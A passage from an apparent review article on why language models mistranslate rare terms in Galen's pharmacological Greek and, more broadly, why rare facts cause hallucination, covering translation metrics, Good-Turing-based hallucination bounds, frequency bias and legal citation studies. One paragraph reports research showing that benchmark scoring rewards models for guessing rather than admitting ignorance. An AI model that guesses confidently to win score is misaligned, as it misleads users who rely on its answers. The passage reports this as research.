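The models may have seen the published translations of *On Mixtures* during training and repeated their wording. BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, offer some support for this. They were 48.6 percent lower for the drug book than for *On Mixtures*. When the team left out passages 3, 8 and 10, the gap in expert scores shrank to 2.1 points, but BLEU scores were still 47.4 percent lower for the drug book. So the models' wording matched the human translations more closely for *On Mixtures*, even when quality was about the same.

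That comparison was uneven, however, because the team had two human translations of *On Mixtures* but only one of the drug book, and a team member made that one for the study. A second translation gives a model's wording more chances to match. When the team scored the output against each published translation separately, the BLEU scores for *On Mixtures* ranged from 0.13 to 0.36, whereas they would expect more than 0.50 from word-for-word copying. They conclude that memorisation probably plays some part, but they can't tell from the evidence how much.

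A comparison of passages with similar vocabulary suggests that memorised translations play a small part. The five drug-book passages with ratios below 0.20 average 95.0, almost exactly the same as *On Mixtures*, so the models could score highly without a published translation. Memorised translations of *On Mixtures* also cannot explain why two passages of the drug book did so much worse than the other eight. However, the first version of the paper, *Terminology Rarity Predicts Catastrophic Failure in LLM Translation of Low-Resource Ancient Languages* (2026), describes the drug book as never "fully" translated, so English versions of some recipes may exist.

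The recipe genre is harder to rule out as a cause of the errors. Passages 8 and 10 are the most densely pharmacological of the ten, and a list of ingredients gives a translator less context for each word than an argument does. The sample has no recipe made up of common words and no philosophical argument full of rare ones, so the design can't separate the effect of genre from that of rarity. The researchers can still argue for rarity because the errors fell on particular obscure terms, and general trouble with recipes should have produced more errors of other kinds. Recipes that call only for wine, honey and oil would make a good test.

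The number of rare words also seems to explain only some of the critical errors. Passages 8 and 10 had about 7.5 critical errors per translation for every 100 rare lemmas, compared with 1.4 in the other drug-book passages. If every rare word carried the same risk, these rates would be similar. The names of minerals and plants may be especially risky because a translator can seldom work out what they refer to from their parts or from the sentence, whereas a rare word built from familiar parts is easier to guess.

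Errors in the Greek text are another possible cause. *On Mixtures* has a modern critical edition, while the drug book has only the faulty 1827 edition, which might help explain the difference between the two works. It is less likely to explain the differences within the drug book, since all ten passages come from the same edition. The places where the team suspects corruption include a discussion of the spleen in passage 2 and some numbers in passage 9, and those passages averaged 87 and 90. Passage 8 or 10 could still contain an undetected error. A garbled ingredient name, for example, would both raise the rare-term ratio and mislead the model.

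Finally, some of the terms are hard for anyone. Scholars don't agree on exactly what *chalkanthos* and *chalkitis*, two copper compounds in passage 8, were. Marking a model down for such a word partly measures the limits of scholarship. Zainaldin and colleagues answer that many of the terms the models got wrong have clear English equivalents, including *oisypos* (wool grease), *elelisphakos* (sage) and *chartes* (papyrus), so disputed meanings can't account for all the failures. Deciding which terms are clear is still a matter of judgement, since they list *melanthion* (black cumin) both as a clear term and as a word whose ancient and modern meanings may differ. Scoring the passages again without the disputed terms would show how much of the collapse remains.

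### Automatic metrics missed the failures

Translation researchers often use automatic metrics because expert marking is slow. The team tested seven, all of which compare the model's output with a human translation. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, also uses the source text. It scored ChatGPT's translation of passage 8 at 73.3 percent, although the experts had given it 0. COMET scores averaged 77.3 percent for the other drug-book passages and fell only to 72.5 percent for passages 8 and 10.

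COMET also ranked some translations in the wrong order. It gave 75.6 percent to Gemini's translation of passage 10, which the experts scored 25.2, and 75.3 percent to ChatGPT's translation of passage 4, which they scored 97.1. The low average difference might still have been useful if the ranking had been right. BLEU had the opposite weakness of giving low scores to good translations that used different words from the reference. It gave 9.1 percent to a translation of passage 6 that the experts scored 95.7, less than the 19.4 percent it gave to Claude's failed translation of passage 8.

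BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the two translations, did best, with a correlation of 0.85 with the expert scores for the drug book. It also gave all six translations of passages 8 and 10 lower scores than any of the other 54, although the margin was only 0.3 percentage points. For *On Mixtures*, its correlation was −0.10, and no other metric had a significant correlation either. These metrics could detect some very bad translations but couldn't tell good ones apart, so a study that mixes very bad and good translations can make a metric look more dependable than it is. To use these metrics on an untranslated book, someone would first have to produce a human translation for comparison.

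COMET probably performed poorly in part because of its training. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested metrics on biomedical texts in 11 language pairs. It found that metrics trained on human ratings did worse in this unfamiliar field, and it traced the drop to that training. Ancient pharmacy texts are even further from the modern texts that people usually rate.

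Other studies have also found errors that metrics miss. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, planted single errors in translations, such as "king" for "duke" or "pigeon" for "crow". Every metric they tested, including COMET, missed some types of error, although all of them scored the original translation above an unrelated or scrambled one. A fluent recipe that names the wrong minerals is much more like a translation with a planted error than a scrambled one. For social media posts, *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that three metrics, including BERTScore, scored translations with severe errors 7 to 31 percent higher than error-free ones. Those errors had a different cause, since most came from translating too literally.

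### Advice to readers

Zainaldin and colleagues consider the models' translations of expository prose serviceable first drafts for readers who know Greek. They recommend using the translations to work out syntax and get an initial sense of an unfamiliar text, since the argument is usually preserved even when individual terms are wrong. Expert readers should treat all technical vocabulary as provisional, check it against the Greek, and watch for places where the Greek is corrupt.

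The study makes a narrower recommendation for readers without Greek, who can use the translations to follow the main claims of expository works but should check anything about substances, parts of the body or diseases against specialist scholarship. They shouldn't use a single machine translation as evidence. This is sensible, but it leaves historians of medicine in a difficult position, because they often read a drug book to learn about the substances. The rare-term ratio can help them choose which pages to show an expert, but it can't identify the mistranslated words on a page.

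The researchers also propose prompting the model to transliterate terms of uncertain meaning and put its best guess in brackets, as human translators of technical Greek already do. They didn't test this. It might alert readers to some errors they would otherwise miss, provided that the model can identify the terms it can't translate reliably.

The findings describe models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may not fail on the same passages. Later models still make serious mistakes in classical texts, however. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translate 1,700 Pali passages. They examined the translations that differed most from three published human versions. A panel of AI judges found major errors in 51.6 percent of the most distant group, and mistakes in doctrinal terms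 were among the most common kinds. That group was selected for being unusual, so the figure isn't an overall error rate.

Zainaldin and colleagues also expect models to fail on rare terminology in any specialist field where general writing dominates the training data, and they recommend word counts as an easy way to flag risky material before an expert sees it. Their evidence comes from one author, one language and 20 passages, so the claim about other fields is still a hypothesis. Metzger cites the Galen result as a reason for building the source novelty index. He found that translations of unusual Pali passages did fail more often, but that the index missed many individual errors.

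## Why rare material leads to errors

Models fail more often on Galen's recipes and on unusual Pali passages. Part of the explanation is statistical and applies to any system that learns from examples. Training data always leaves out some facts, and a system that imitates the data will fill the gaps with guesses. Other causes come from how language models handle text. They split rare words into pieces, favour common answers and sometimes fail to use what they have learned.

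### Estimating what the data leaves out

Imagine a training set with 20 statements of people's birthdays, all of them true:

| Person | Statements |
|---|---|
| Ada | 6 |
| Bruno | 5 |
| Clara | 3 |
| Dev | 2 |
| Elif, Farid, Greta and Hugo | 1 each |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. The estimate is the share of statements so far that are about people mentioned exactly once, here 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species.

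To see why it works, suppose we remove one of the 20 statements at random and check whether the other 19 mention the same person. They do if the statement was about Ada, but not if it was about Elif, Farid, Greta or Hugo, so the removed statement is about someone new in 4 cases out of 20. The next statement will come from the same source, so it should mention someone new roughly as often.

The estimate depends on the share of statements, which can be much smaller than the share of people. Four of the eight people appear only once, but they account for a fifth of the statements.

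The estimate is very accurate for large collections. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), it is too high by at most 1 ÷ N on average, where N is the number of observations. With a million observations, the supplement's formula puts the estimate within about half a percentage point of the true chance, 95 percent of the time. With 20 observations, the formula's margin of error is too wide to rule out any value.

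### From missing facts to false statements

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the Good-Turing estimate to show how often some models must hallucinate. The theorem applies to an idealised base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to answer people. It assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that false alternatives far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some gives no clue to the others.

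A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with any given probability make up the same share of real writing as of its output. For example, if it generates 1,000 statements with a probability of 0.01 percent each, together they make up 10 percent of its output and must also make up 10 percent of real writing.

For the birthdays, the argument runs as follows:

1. About 20 percent of future statements will be about people who are missing from the training data.
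2. A calibrated model has to leave room for them, so about 20 percent of its own output will also be new.
3. The data gives no clue to a new person's birthday, and only one date in 365 is right, so nearly all of the new statements will be false.

The exact result includes corrections for miscalibration and for chance:

share of false statements ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 3r ÷ q − √(6 ln(6 ÷ q) ÷ n)

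Here r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, q is the chance that the bound fails, n is the number of training documents and ln is the natural logarithm. The result holds for any learning method.

Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about what somebody ate for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. With a million documents and a 1 percent chance that the bound fails, the last term is only 0.006, and r is negligible because so many lunches are possible. The bound works badly for birthdays, however, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. 3r ÷ q is then 0.82, so the bound is almost always below zero.

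The theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent facts that usually appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, which authors and indexes repeat. Models have still invented many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. The theorem also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

### The bound for questions and answers

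In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the theorem to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min_c |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

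- err is the model's error rate, the probability that its response is a plausible falsehood.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.
- c is a prompt and |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to it. min_c selects the prompt with the fewest. For birthdays the number is 364.
- N is the number of training examples.
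- δ is the miscalibration. To find it, take all the responses that the model gives with a probability above 1 / min_c |E_c|. δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the text it learned from.

With a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N) / √N | Lowest possible error rate |
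|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no bound |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |

Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. At 100 million examples, it is close to the singleton rate, and a miscalibration of 0.05 would lower it from 0.18 to 0.13. The bound is nearly as high as it could be, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate, with the same 100 million examples, is at most about 0.201.

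The proof compares generating answers with judging them. Judging means separating correct answers from random wrong ones in an equal mixture of the two. Any language model can be used as a judge if a program accepts the answers to which the model gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate in generating answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them, minus small corrections. For a person who is missing from the training data, the model's judgements don't depend on the true birthday, which could just as well have been picked at random after training, so they are wrong half the time on average. Doubling that gives an error rate of about one on such questions, so the overall error rate must be about as large as the share of questions whose answers are missing. The singleton rate estimates that share.

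The model that Kalai and colleagues construct memorises every birthday in the training data, including those that appear only once. It guesses only for people whose birthdays are missing, so all its errors fall there. Facts seen once therefore indicate how much is missing, but the theorem gives no reason for a model to get those facts wrong. This supports a rarity score that flags terms with a count of zero, as the not-found ratio does, but it doesn't explain why a word that occurs 40 times in a corpus should be risky. That risk must come from imperfect learning, such as the forgetting that Gottesman and colleagues observed in small models.

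### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply better to Galen's ingredients than to the rest of his prose, because the link between a mineral and its name is close to an arbitrary fact. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to add content that contradicts a document it has been given, and they include translation here, because checking the output against the document could remove such errors. But checking against the Greek won't help a model that has never learned what a word means.

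The bounds also describe an average over the same mix of questions as in the training data. A model with an error rate of at least 18 percent could make almost no errors about Einstein but be wrong almost every time about people who appear only in one obituary. Someone who asks only about obscure people will see far more errors than the average, and the theorems can't estimate the risk of error on any single question.

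The theorems don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in the theorems' sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The bound depends on calibration. Learning to predict text naturally produces calibration, but later training can change it. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

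Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, which scores 1/365 of a point on average, does better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would lose almost nine on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90 percent sure. Their 2026 version keeps both halves of the argument and contrasts one-off details, where a base model cannot avoid errors, with recurring patterns such as grammar, where it can.

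### Novel output as the source of error

Kalai and Vempala's theorem might suggest that a developer could prevent hallucination by making a model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this works only if the model also stops producing new statements. Their innovation rate is the share of a model's output that doesn't appear in its training data. In the same idealised world, where all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. The amount follows from the innovation rate:

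share of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (q × U))

K is the maximum number of true statements, U is the number of statements missing from the training data, and q is again the chance that the bound fails. If K is a million, U is a billion and q is 5 percent, the expression in brackets is 0.98. A model with an innovation rate of 30 percent would produce falsehoods at least 29.4 percent of the time.

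One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which uses weaker assumptions, shrinks to zero as the training data grows, so it left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule that out as long as the model's innovation rate stays above zero. They suggest that feedback on which outputs are true could reduce hallucination without making the model less inventive.

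The innovation rate would be a poor predictor for translation, because almost every translated sentence is new, whether good or bad, and the source text gives the model plenty of evidence about what the sentence should be. Das and Srivastava tested the idea only on very simple models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that a human and four AI judges rejected, but the judges decided only whether a text could be a review and didn't check any facts.

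### Experiments that control how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily start with one film's details and finish with another's, producing a plausible record that matches no real film.

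Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theorem sets the minimum share of false records at the share of once-seen facts minus miscalibration. The results are consistent with this minimum because miscalibration rose too.

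Miao and Kearns then changed the miscalibration while keeping the once-seen share fixed. They gave some training records extra weight, as if the model had seen them one more time. In some cases, doing this for about 6 percent of the records halved the hallucination rate. Giving every record extra weight had no effect, because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

The second set of experiments used four small language models and 10,000 invented biographies. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In one test, 28 percent of the facts appeared once, and Miao and Kearns repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, an older Google model, fell by about 40 percent.

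Late repetition, which worked for the two T5 models, made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repetition at the start reduced GPT-2's hallucination by 8 to 10 percent. Because GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots, this smaller reduction is probably the better guide to what repetition could do for them, though even that is a long extrapolation from models of this size.

The improvement may also matter little to someone with a specific question. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination when the models wrote biographies freely, and separately measured errors when the models completed prompts for a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday. After the late repetition, T5-Small hallucinated much less, but its accuracy on prompts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it kept slowly improving. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model favour facts it has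 learned well. That helps when the subject is left open, but it may not help a historian who needs to know about one obscure plaster.

### Rare words in pieces

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, but most rare words are split into several. If "litharge", a form of lead oxide, were split into "lit", "har" and "ge", the training data would contain those pieces mainly in words unrelated to lead. The model would have to learn the meaning from the combination, which would seldom appear.

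Splitting words into tokens seems to cause some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and across ten trials it answered either two or three. The model may receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K, so its input doesn't directly show the individual letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out step by step and counted correctly. But most translation doesn't depend on spelling the way counting letters does.

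Translation offers only indirect evidence. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and measured the share of a model's vocabulary that a sample of each language uses. The Arabic sample, for example, used 2,469 of one Qwen model's 151,669 tokens, or 1.6 percent. A low share suggests that the vocabulary has few tokens suited to the language, so its words break into small, general-purpose pieces. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low shares, and most models translated them poorly. The correlation between this share and translation quality ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, except for one version of DeepSeek, where it was 0.32.

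These figures compare languages rather than words. A language with few tokens of its own usually also has little training text, and that alone could explain the poor translations. The study also measured quality mainly with COMET, the metric that missed the worst failures in Galen. Splitting is a plausible contributor, but the evidence for it will remain weak until someone runs a better test, comparing equally rare words that a program splits into different numbers of pieces.

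### The pull towards common answers

There is much better evidence that models favour common answers over rare ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second how common the answer is. When the fit is uncertain, the model tends to give the more common answer. This should happen even in tasks with one correct answer, where frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but 53 percent when it was an unlikely one. It could also count 30 items but failed with 29, a number that appears much less often in writing. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025)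 cites a similar gap for decoding a simple cipher, with 51 percent accuracy for likely sentences and 13 percent for unlikely ones.

Reasoning models show the same pattern in a weaker form. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 decoded 92 percent of the cipher messages with the most likely answers and 47 percent of those with the least likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. Current models would do far better on such puzzles, but research from 2026 shows that the underlying tendency persists in more recent models.

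Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found how models represent it. In the last step before choosing a token, a model multiplies a list of numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In all four model families they examined, a single direction in that matrix encodes how common each token is. The model's position along this direction gives a number, λ, that determines how much overall frequency counts:

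chance of a token is proportional to (its overall frequency)^λ × support from the context

Suppose a common word is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, and the context favours the rare word by 10 to 1. If λ is 1, the common word is still ten times as likely to appear as the rare one. If λ is 0.5, the two are equally likely, and if λ is 0, the rare word is ten times as likely as the common one.

Liu and colleagues measured λ as models read 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high and fell as the text provided more information. It stayed high when they shuffled the words, and jumped when they spliced in an unrelated article. λ was generally lower in larger models than in smaller ones, and lower in reasoning models than in the versions they came from. In one small model, reducing λ improved answers to school mathematics problems and raising it made them worse, so λ affects behaviour.

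This suggests how a model could mistranslate a dense list of unfamiliar drugs. If the model learns little from the surrounding words, it will rely more on how common each term is, and may replace an obscure mineral with a familiar one. Nobody has tested this on Galen. A simple test would be whether the wrong terms in the failed translations are more common in English than the right ones.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, traced a similar bias to the training data. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training data for OLMo 2 mentions France three times as often. Small models trained from scratch first chose whichever country appeared more often in their training data. The models then chose by position in the question, and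 later learned to compare areas only if the data included enough worked examples.

When Chan and colleagues evened out how often the training text mentioned each country, the model's preference for the country mentioned more often became much weaker. This is evidence that the difference in frequency causes the preference, although selecting different text may have changed other things too. The preference also faded with training but never disappeared, and accuracy remained higher when the right answer was the country mentioned more often. The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, showed the same preference early in training in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

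McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the output influenced accuracy more than the probability of the input. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into a cipher, its accuracy was 21 percent for likely inputs and 11 percent for unlikely ones, a smaller gap than for outputs. A predictor that uses only the input can't measure the probability of the right answer directly. In translation, though, a rare Greek term usually needs a rare English one, so counting rare words in the source is an indirect way to estimate how unusual the right translation will be.

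### Knowledge that a model fails to use

A model can also get an answer wrong even though it has learned the relevant fact. This is clearest when the model answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another. In RedirectQA, changing only the name used for a person often changed the answer. The model had evidently learned the fact in training but failed to recall it when the question used the less familiar name.

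Other recent evidence is less direct. Chan and colleagues cite *Knowing the facts but choosing the shortcut*, a 2026 study by Lehmann and colleagues that identified three biases in how fully trained models compare things. The experiment on λ suggests that models can also fail to retrieve mathematical knowledge they have, since Liu and colleagues got more correct answers from a model without teaching it anything new. Neither result shows what share of errors on rare terms comes from failed retrieval rather than missing knowledge.

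The difference affects what a reader should do about a flagged term. If the model has stored the meaning, asking again with a synonym or more context may retrieve it. If the meaning was never in the training data, rewording will only produce another guess, and the reader needs a dictionary or an expert. A reader can't tell which case applies from a low count in a reference corpus.

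## Whether rarity predicts errors in other fields

Outside ancient languages, the best evidence that rarity predicts errors comes from short factual questions. Their answers are easy to mark, and for some models researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training data. In law, medicine and modern translation, rare material is often difficult for other reasons too, and few studies separate the effect of rarity from those other reasons.

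### Questions about facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large question sets. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, the largest open model they tested, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. The counts were rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

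Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team compared the models with people who were given the background text. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that lost many documents but changed little on those that had few to begin with, which both models mostly got wrong. The deletions removed 30 percent of the training text and made the second model slightly worse overall, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop that grew with the number of deleted documents. Exposure to a fact therefore seems to affect accuracy directly.

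Accuracy also correlated overall with the number of documents that mentioned the question's subject, a count that an input-side predictor could use. But the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. A count based on the question alone may therefore be least informative for the rarest facts.

The team also counted relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five collections of English text, and the rank correlations between the collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large English collection is usually rare in the others, which supports using a substitute corpus. For general questions in English, the choice of corpus probably matters less than one might expect, but these correlations are little guide to a small corpus of Greek literature.

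*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested whether the popularity of a question's subject, which can be looked up from the question alone, predicts a correct answer. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models, so even for GPT-3, popularity accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in correctness.

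Popularity also predicted errors much better for some kinds of questions than for others. It predicted them well for questions about directors, but not for questions about which country something is in. Accuracy on the country questions was high even for obscure subjects, apparently because the models could guess the country from the name, for example that a village with a Polish name is in Poland.

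### Scale, reasoning and search

These early studies suggested that making models larger would help little with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-3 answered 19 percent correctly, only slightly more than the 15 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that good accuracy on rare facts could require a quadrillion parameters.

Newer models have learned far more rare facts than that suggested. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to know whether a model had failed to store a fact or had stored it but couldn't recall it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model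 could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the question and answer. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

So for facts like these, most errors on rare material come from failed recall, and the other leading models showed the same pattern. Missing knowledge matters more in smaller models. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored and could not work out fell from 85 to 23 percent.

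Reasoning narrows the gap in failure rates between rare and popular facts from 21 to 12.5 percentage points, but popularity remains just as useful for ranking facts by risk. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro fails on 37 percent of the rare facts it has stored and 15 percent of the popular ones, about 2.4 times as often. With reasoning, it fails on about 17 and 4 percent, or about four times as often. Using page views as a risk score for these two groups would give an AUC of about 0.64 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Both are modest and would probably be lower if the test included facts of medium popularity.

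Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, though, and a 100-word passage may contain clues to the missing fact. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on more obscure material. The 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers, and the hardest are about little-known institutions and rarely cited computer scientists. GPT-5.5 answered 67 percent of the sixth tier correctly, but the leading models answered only about 22 to 28 percent of the seventh correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses.

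Li found that among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error, although reasoning has improved quickly at any given size. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a general method for solving problems but has to store each arbitrary fact separately.

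Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. It helped most in the third and fourth tiers and not at all in the seventh. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' results if reasoning helps a model recall stored facts but can't supply missing ones. Li's tiers are not an independent test of rarity because they depend on which of six reference models could answer each question, so part of the steady decline in accuracy from one tier to the next is built in. The scoring also gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so it underestimates what cautious models know.

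Li gives an example of models gradually learning a rare fact. Students at a Chinese university run a hacking contest called Hackergame. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023. A risk score based on old failures can therefore go out of date quickly.

*CommonWhy* (2026) controlled for difficulty differently. It asked models why-questions about well-known and obscure entities, using the same set of commonsense rules for both. Every model did worse on the obscure entities, so obscurity lowered accuracy even when the reasoning was of the same kind.

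Some rare facts are also disputed, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models could report the conflicting accounts. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points, but it caused some new errors, in which a model treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

Retrieval can help models answer questions about obscure facts. In the PopQA experiments, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular questions, retrieval sometimes made large models worse because the paragraph was misleading. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval reduced the dependence on training data but didn't remove it. Current search tools should do better than these early systems, but they still need a page that contains the answer, and there may be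 no such page for the most obscure facts.

### Law

Lawyers and journalists write about many US Supreme Court decisions at length, while most district court decisions get little attention. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) used this difference to test four models from 2023. It took 5,000 published cases from each of the three levels of federal court and asked the models questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court affirmed the earlier ruling.

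The models invented the fewest answers about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. Error rates also varied with the prominence of individual cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports overall error rates from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2.

Part of the difference between courts comes from the number of possible answers, not from exposure. One question asked which court had decided a case, and the citation in the question revealed the court's level. This left one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for an appeals court and 94 for a district court. A model guessing at random among these would score 100, 8 and 1 percent.

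Later models invent fewer cases than early ones, but the rate hasn't fallen steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 percent of their citations, the best GPT-4o models invented 1.2 percent, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.6 percent. These figures cover only cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the citation, so they leave out real cases that a model misdescribes.

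GPT-4o also cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for one GPT-4o model. GPT-4o therefore made fewer errors even though its cases were more obscure, so a risk score fitted to one model could be badly wrong for its successor. The results can't show whether obscurity raised the risk of error within a single model, because the models chose which cases to cite and nonexistent cases have no citation count.

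Checking citations against an incomplete database can make rarity look like a stronger predictor of errors than it is. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) kept the models' output fixed and changed only the database used to check it, and the measured rate of invented citations changed with the database's coverage. A real case that is missing from the database is counted as invented. Obscure cases are probably the most likely to be missing, so a small database will tend to inflate their measured error rate the most.

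Models seem to make errors less often when citing statutes than when citing precedents. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9 percent of the precedents models cited but only 14.8 percent of the statutes. Rarity may explain some of this, since textbooks and judgments quote the main codes repeatedly, but the study didn't count how often each source appears in training text. Including legal texts in the prompt reduced errors, though OpenAI's o3 still got 23 percent of its citations wrong.

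Thai law may be a case of rare material that models handle well. Far less has been written about it than about American law, yet 13 proprietary models tested in *NitiBench+* (2026) almost never cited a Thai law or section that doesn't exist, even from memory. Some small open models invented around 20 percent of their citations. The test is lenient, however, because a citation passes as long as the section exists, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

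American case law remains harder to recall. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested models on 1,000 real judicial opinions and found that they still struggled to produce exact citations without a search tool. A case citation is close to an arbitrary fact, since its volume and page numbers can't be inferred from the dispute.

Errors also depend on how much detail a question asks for. *CLaw* (2025) asked models to identify where passages of Chinese law come from. The models found the right paragraph only about a third as often as the right article. A paragraph appears in print whenever its whole article does, so rarity can't explain much of this difference.

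### Medicine and programming

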